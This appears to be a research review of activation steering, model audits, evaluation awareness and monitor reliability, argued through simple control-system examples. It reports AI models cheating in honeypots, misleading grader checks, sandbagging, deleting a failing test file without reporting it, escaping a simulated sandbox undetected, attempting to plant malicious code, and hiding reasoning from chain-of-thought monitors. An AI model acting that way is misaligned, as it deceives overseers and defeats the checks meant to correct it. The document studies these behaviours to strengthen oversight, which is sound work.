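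The theorem concerns exact matches between steered and natural activations, not the distance between them. In theory, a steering vector a billion times shorter would also move activations outside the natural set without changing a word of the output, so the theorem doesn't show that steered states are dangerous. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, although a test on a model with 4-bit weights gave the same result. The theorem does show that tests of the unsteered model, however many prompts they include, never reach the exact states in which a steered model operates, so the developer has to measure g and c with steering switched on.

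Mishra and colleagues note that the altered model misbehaved 8 percent of the time in one trial of Anthropic's experiment on test awareness. No prompt puts the model in exactly the altered state, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use.

### What strong steering costs

Coherence can drop abruptly as steering gets stronger. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at 16 layers at once on 313 harmful requests. All the answers passed a coherence test at a strength of 1, but only 20 percent passed at 3 and 1 percent at 5. The usable range for these vectors therefore ends below 3, and a feedback loop that keeps raising the strength to reach its target could easily exceed it.

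Damage to a model's abilities starts earlier and is harder to see. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) set limits on this damage in advance. Raj steered seven behaviors, such as refusal and sycophancy, in both directions in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, Raj looked for the strength that had the greatest effect without lowering scores on three standard benchmarks, including MMLU, by more than a fixed number of percentage points. Raj then tested that strength, unchanged, on new questions.

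| Permitted loss | Cases in which any steering was allowed | Cases that kept both the effect and the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Across all the selected settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer almost as much on new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). Most failures came from the benchmarks. Some were probably statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges, because a case passed only if the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval was within the limit. If steering corrects 2 percent of 1,500 answers and spoils another 2 percent, the true loss is zero, but the interval still extends to a loss of about one percentage point.

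The limits protected only the abilities they covered. At steering strengths chosen to allow a 3-point loss in those abilities, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell by 10 points on average. With only 64 questions, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Prediction of ordinary text also got worse, and more so at greater strengths.

In free text, steering sometimes increased a behavior it was meant to reduce. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 4 for each behavior. Steering against sycophancy lowered its rating from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering toward it raised the rating to 2.77. But steering in either direction raised the hallucination rating from 1.86 to about 2.08, so a developer who relied on the multiple-choice results to reduce hallucination would have slightly increased it.

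A steering strength chosen on prompts in one language can also do more harm in another. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* chose a strength for each method on English prompts and then switched to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For difference-of-means steering on Gemma-2-2B, the gain in the target concept stayed at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the loss in how well answers addressed the request more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.61. A controller that measured only the target concept would not have detected this change. The loss grew for 11 of the 13 methods compared.

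### Effects on unrelated safety behavior

A steering vector that doesn't change benchmark scores may still change how a model behaves toward its users. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to suppress refusal, reduce two kinds of hallucination or reduce two kinds of bias. They used five steering methods and measured the results on 18 datasets, including tests of sycophancy, moral judgment and political opinion.

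The overall side-effect score is a root mean square, which emphasizes large changes. If four unrelated scores move by 1, 1, 1 and 10 points, for example, the result is about 5. Reasoning hardly changed, with side effects always below 2 points. Scores on social behaviors such as sycophancy fell most, by up to 76 percent. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26 percent in some models but hardly affected them in Qwen-2.5-7B. Reducing hallucination shifted political answers up to 28 percent to the left in one model and up to 25 percent to the right in another. A developer therefore can't use the side effects measured in one model to predict those in another.

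Ong and colleagues covered more behaviors, 67 in total, and counted how often steering one changed another. Between 33 and 50 percent of pairs showed a statistically significant effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from the particular directions and not from disturbing the model. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviors. Much of the change is a general shift toward more elaborate or terser responses.

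Comparing the directions of two steering vectors doesn't reveal these effects. In 18 to 26 percent of the pairs where each vector significantly affected the other's behavior, the two effects had opposite signs. For instance, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two vectors can't predict both effects because it is the same in either order. A vector that overlapped little with the refusal direction could also still affect refusal.

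Ong and colleagues had more success with a numerical model of how a change spreads through the layers, which they fitted to unsteered text. The model predicted the correct sign for 68 to 78 percent of the large side effects it flagged. These predictions are useful for deciding what to test, but they are wrong too often to replace testing.

### Moderate strength and conditional steering

Defenders of steering can reply that it doesn't have to be this strong or applied to every prompt. The evidence for moderate steering is fairly good, given the nearly linear averages, the coherent answers at a strength of 1, and Raj's results with a permitted loss of 3 points. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* also found that some weak steering improved scores it wasn't aimed at, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement.

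Siu and colleagues tested a simple way to keep steering moderate. For each candidate setting, they ran the model on ordinary instructions with and without steering and used KL divergence to measure how much its next-token probabilities differed. They discarded any setting with an average divergence above 0.1. Without this filter, steering worked better on refusal and hallucination, but the side effects often more than doubled.

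They also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. This suppressed refusal as effectively as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of the filtered version. It did poorly on bias because the test questions resembled ordinary instructions, so the vector was applied when it shouldn't have been. It also didn't always prevent serious side effects. When the researchers used it to reduce one type of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the model became easier to jailbreak, much more biased and less moral in its judgments.

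The switch adds a classifier to the loop, which can turn steering on for harmless requests or leave it off for harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the switch turns steering on for 99 percent of those and 2 percent of the harmless ones. Side effects then reach about 20,000 harmless requests instead of 999,000, but ten harmful requests get no steering. For those ten, the effective g is zero, which is outside the range the feedback loop was built for. An attacker who can find wording that keeps the switch off can use it to avoid steering on every harmful request.

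## Whether harm can develop where the measurements do not show it

A controller can respond only to what its sensors measure. In the hidden-growth plant, the sensor measures only the component that shrinks, not the one that grows by 20 percent a step, which represents harm here. If both start at 1 and nobody intervenes, after 20 steps the sensor reads about one millionth and the harm has grown to about 38.

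### Why a cleverer controller does not help

Suppose the same controller runs two copies of this plant, one starting at (0, 0) and the other at (0, 1). The controller can be arbitrarily sophisticated, and may be nonlinear, store every measurement or learn as it runs. Both sensors read zero at first, so it applies the same input to both copies. That input moves both copies equally, so the readings match at the next step and every step after.

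The gap between the two hidden components therefore grows by 20 percent each step, whatever the controller does. After 20 steps it is 38, so at least one copy has a hidden component of size 19 or more. Random inputs don't change this, because the gap stays the same when both copies receive the same random draws.

The operator's inputs are enough to control the system, but she can't tell which copy she has, so she doesn't know which inputs to use. Inputs of about −2.06 and then 1.03 would bring the second copy to (0, 0) in two steps. The same inputs would give the first copy a hidden component of −1.44.

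### Hidden states that do no damage

A hidden state is harmless if it never affects anything people care about, so developers don't need to measure everything a model computes. The measured output only needs to cover the performance output. It does if any two starting states that produce the same measurements forever, under the same inputs, also produce the same performance output. For control, it's enough that any difference in performance output between two such states dies out.

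A growing hidden component can have a large effect later, so it can't be dismissed just because its effect is small now. Suppose the performance output in the hidden-growth plant is the first component plus e times the second, which is the hidden one. With e = 0, the hidden component's growth doesn't affect performance. With e = 0.01, a hidden component that starts at 1 contributes only 0.01 to the performance output at first, but 0.38 after 20 steps and about 15 after 40.

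In a nonlinear system, the effect may also be zero at first and appear later. If the hidden component has no effect until it reaches 10, and it gets there on the thirteenth step, a test of 12 steps will show no effect. A language model that misbehaves only in circumstances its testers never create presents the same problem, even if nothing inside it grows.

### What the text reveals about a language model's state

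*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an outsider can recover a language model's starting state (observability) and whether she can recover its current state (reconstructibility). The paper defines the state as the last c tokens, where c is the length of text the model can process at once. Each new token pushes out the oldest one.

After t steps, the last t tokens of the state are the ones the model has written. After c steps, the whole state consists of tokens the outsider has seen, so the model is reconstructible. If she can also see the text the model started from, she knows the starting state too, so the model is observable.

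This argument depends on the model passing information to its later steps only through words. Liu and colleagues prove that if a model instead feeds a vector of numbers back to itself, its state can be impossible to recover from its output. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* warns that developers could adopt this kind of reasoning to improve performance, which would make monitoring a model's written reasoning useless.

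Observability also fails if the model receives text the outsider can't see. Companies that build on language models usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. Liu and colleagues call two internal trajectories indistinguishable if they produce the same text in response to the same user prompt. They tried many hidden inputs in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with user prompts from a dataset of film-review sentences, and looked for the largest group of trajectories that remained indistinguishable over up to 100 tokens.

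| What the user cannot see | Largest group, GPT-2 | Largest group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| A fixed vector, the average of ten random tokens | 70% | 15% |
| How much a memory stores from the previous step | about 80% | about 30% |

These percentages overstate the danger in one respect. A random token at the start of a conversation may have so little influence that it would never change the text, in which case the hidden difference is the harmless kind. Both models are also old, and the researchers always chose the most likely next token.

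The user can narrow the possibilities by choosing her prompt carefully. When Liu and colleagues optimized the prompt to separate 1,000 candidate hidden tokens in GPT-2, the largest group that she still couldn't tell apart fell to about 1 percent of the candidates, or around ten tokens.

They also constructed a case in which the hidden difference did affect the output. LLaMA-2-7B answered a question about language models normally with one hidden input, but with another it wrote the same first sentence and then directed the reader to a link. A monitor that saw only the conversation could not have distinguished the two responses until after that sentence.

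A developer who controls the system prompt doesn't have this blind spot, but she may have similar ones, because an agent's state includes anything that feeds into the model. If an agent reads notes from an earlier session that the log doesn't record, the log no longer determines what the agent will do next.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

A developer can know a model's whole state and still not know what the model is disposed to do. Researchers can test whether audits reveal such dispositions by planting one in a model and seeing which auditors find it.

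In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, which are programs that developers often use to score a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

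This result supports giving auditors more access, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability. The successful teams had two advantages, and one of them, the ability to search the training data, requires no understanding of activations. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

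Later audits have been less favorable to internal tools. *AuditBench* (2026) had an AI agent audit 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published an auditing game with ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. A little further training brought out the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too.

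A clean audit should reassure a developer more when the audit is better at finding hidden objectives. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her model has one. If her audit finds 75 percent of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2.7 percent. If it finds only half of them, the chance is still about 5.3 percent.

Both figures depend on the assumption that an objective that arose by accident is as easy to find as a planted one. Specialists interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether we can learn anything meaningful from this kind of evidence, which comes from staged tests of misalignment.

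### Models that recognize a test

An audit also loses value if the model behaves differently because it is being audited. Even if the model has no hidden plan, the audit would give a wrong measure of how it behaves the rest of the time.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) showed that linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests, so this fairly old model already represented them as artificial.

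More recent models often consider in writing whether they are being tested. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article by 凤凰网科技, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, did so in 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test by UK AISI. Because a model can consider this without acting on it, Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which cheema describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly signs of test awareness in the activations are connected to what the model did. A rating of 6 or more means they are connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

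But as Cheema points out, this measure doesn't reveal whether the choice was better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. Two other pieces of evidence show that it could be either.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a honeypot, a test environment that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. A developer whose tests all resembled the labeled version would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating rate about fivefold.

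The experiment took only a few days, and peralice chose the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier work. The 34 percent figure may also understate the rate in real use, since the model could have suspected a test without being told. It is at least as troubling that, in some runs from the same work, the model misled the person checking the graders. The graders had reported cheating, and the model's explanation made this look like a grading error until closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solution.

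In the second case, the model's belief that it was in a test seems to have made its behavior worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reproduced the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

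Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation isn't real. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may have produced it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in such tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater test awareness explains the improvement. More tests of the same kind can't settle the question, since both explanations predict good results.

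### Suppressing the signs of awareness

Developers can try to separate the explanations by suppressing the signs of test awareness in a model's activations, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models. Suppression made Claude Mythos Preview behave slightly worse, and it increased deception in Claude Opus 4.7 by more than it had in previous models.

The developer will underestimate the effect if the model represents its suspicion in several ways and she suppresses only one, and she will overestimate it if the steering damages the model's judgment in general. She can check for general damage by steering with unrelated vectors of the same length. To check for remaining suspicion, she needs a second measurement that she did not use to choose the vector.

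These experiments require access to the activations. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that outside evaluators need such access because some test awareness never appears in the written reasoning. Without this access, an evaluator who sees good behavior can only guess how much of it depends on test awareness.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report rates severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment as very unlikely, based partly on the company's alignment tests. It rates catastrophic harm from such misalignment, if it did exist, as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

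In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

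A model that can't do much damage is safe whatever it is disposed to do, so nobody has to measure its dispositions. In control terms, this reassurance comes from the reachable set (the states the system can get to) rather than from the sensors. It weakens as models become more capable, and the sensors would have to improve to replace it.

### Written reasoning as a measurement

The most widely used way to monitor an AI system is to have a second model read its chain of thought, usually along with a record of its actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

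One of these properties is that a model has to write down its steps to solve a hard problem. UK AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without doing so, measuring difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. No earlier model had solved problems that take more than about 6 minutes, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40. Anyone who reads only the text cannot measure the unwritten part of a computation, which can now include much longer calculations.

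Newer models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave topics out without being told to.

Another experiment used a monitor that had access only to the models' actions. UK AISI gave models the chance to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the most weakly protected version, 45 percent of the escape attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, which made up 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this version, about 16 percent of its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The institute tested a pre-release model with its safeguards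 switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm. The institute still considers them useful, especially where misbehavior takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but it has seen no sign that the trend toward harder monitoring will reverse on its own. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests some causes of this trend. The better a model predicts text after its initial training, the more it can work out without writing, and some changes to its architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give it more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies,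 but concludes that written reasoning will become harder to use for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

### Adding a sensor without explaining what it reads

If the existing measurements miss something, a developer can add another measurement. In the hidden-growth plant, she could attach a probe whose reading is c times the hidden component, and set each input to −0.8 times that reading. Each step would then multiply the hidden component by 1.2 − 0.8c.

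| Probe's response, c | Hidden component multiplied each step by | Its size after 20 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | nearly 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 38 |
| −0.2 | 1.36 | about 470 |

The loop is stable for any c between 0.25 and 2.75. The developer doesn't need to know the exact value of c, why the component grows or what it represents. The probe can also be biased. With c = 1 and a reading that is always 0.1 too low, the harm settles at 0.13 instead of continuing to grow. This is the best case for control without interpretation, because adding one crude sensor makes an otherwise impossible problem easy.

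Language models offer partial examples of such sensors. Persona vectors predict a trait before the model begins its answer. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a simple probe for desperation showed rising activation as the model repeatedly failed at a task. The activation rose before any misconduct appeared and fell once the model had cheated on the test. A developer could have used that reading to stop the task without deciding what, if anything, desperation means in a language model.

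Another remedy is to identify the mechanism. A developer who knew why repeated failure leads to cheating might be able to change the model to prevent it, or predict when the probe would stop working. Such a prediction would be useful in cases like c = 0.2 in the table, where the probe still responds in the right direction but the harm grows by 4 percent a step, which is easy to miss in a short test.

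Internal sensors do fail in practice. In another test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't report the deletion. Its written reasoning never referred to grading. A tool that translates activations into short phrases produced phrases about a grader on about 10 percent of the tokens, including a worry about being penalized. The features of a sparse autoencoder showed signs that the model knew it was breaking a rule, but no signs that it was thinking about a grader. Anthropic is inclined to believe the phrase tool and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

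If Anthropic's researchers had used only the autoencoder, they would have had no evidence that the model was thinking about its grade. A negative result is informative only if someone has shown that the tool responds when the condition is present. Anthropic also cautions that its emotion probes respond to an emotion in any character in the text, including the user or a fictional person. This caution applies to other probes too, since a deception probe with the same flaw would give a false positive whenever a model summarized a spy novel.

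### Evidence that a probe is enough

In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, found that oversight methods such as activation probes largely work for current systems. A developer can test whether she can keep relying on probes without understanding what they measure.

The probe has to react early enough for someone to act. Suppose harm grows by 20 percent a step and starts to do damage at a level of 10. A probe that detects it at 0.5 gives the operator 16 steps to act, while one that detects it only at 5 gives her 3. For an agent, the developer could measure how many actions it takes between the first alarm and its first irreversible action.

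She also needs evidence about harms that nobody had in mind when building the probe. Planted objectives can help if the people who plant them work separately from those who build the probes. One group would train models with many kinds of hidden objectives, some of which appear only in long tasks or in particular circumstances. A second group would use only numerical probes, and a third would also try to explain the mechanism. The second and third groups would both set their alarms on ordinary prompts, with the same rate of false alarms, and then be tested in circumstances they had not seen.

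If the group with only probes caught as many of the objectives as the group that also had explanations of the mechanism, the explanations would have added nothing to detection. If the probe-only group did as well on familiar prompts but worse on new ones, the explanations would have provided a reason to expect the probe readings to hold beyond the familiar prompts. No published audit has made this comparison. The 2025 audit gave its better-equipped teams training data as well as access to internals, and later audits compared tools without separating probes that only detect from explanations that predict.

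The developer would have to repeat the comparison with the controller switched on because, as with the toxicity probes, a reading that the controller holds down may no longer track the harm. In the plant, c would then fall toward zero. She can check for this with a second probe that the controller never uses. If the first probe's reading falls and the second's doesn't, the controller is probably suppressing the reading without reducing the harm.
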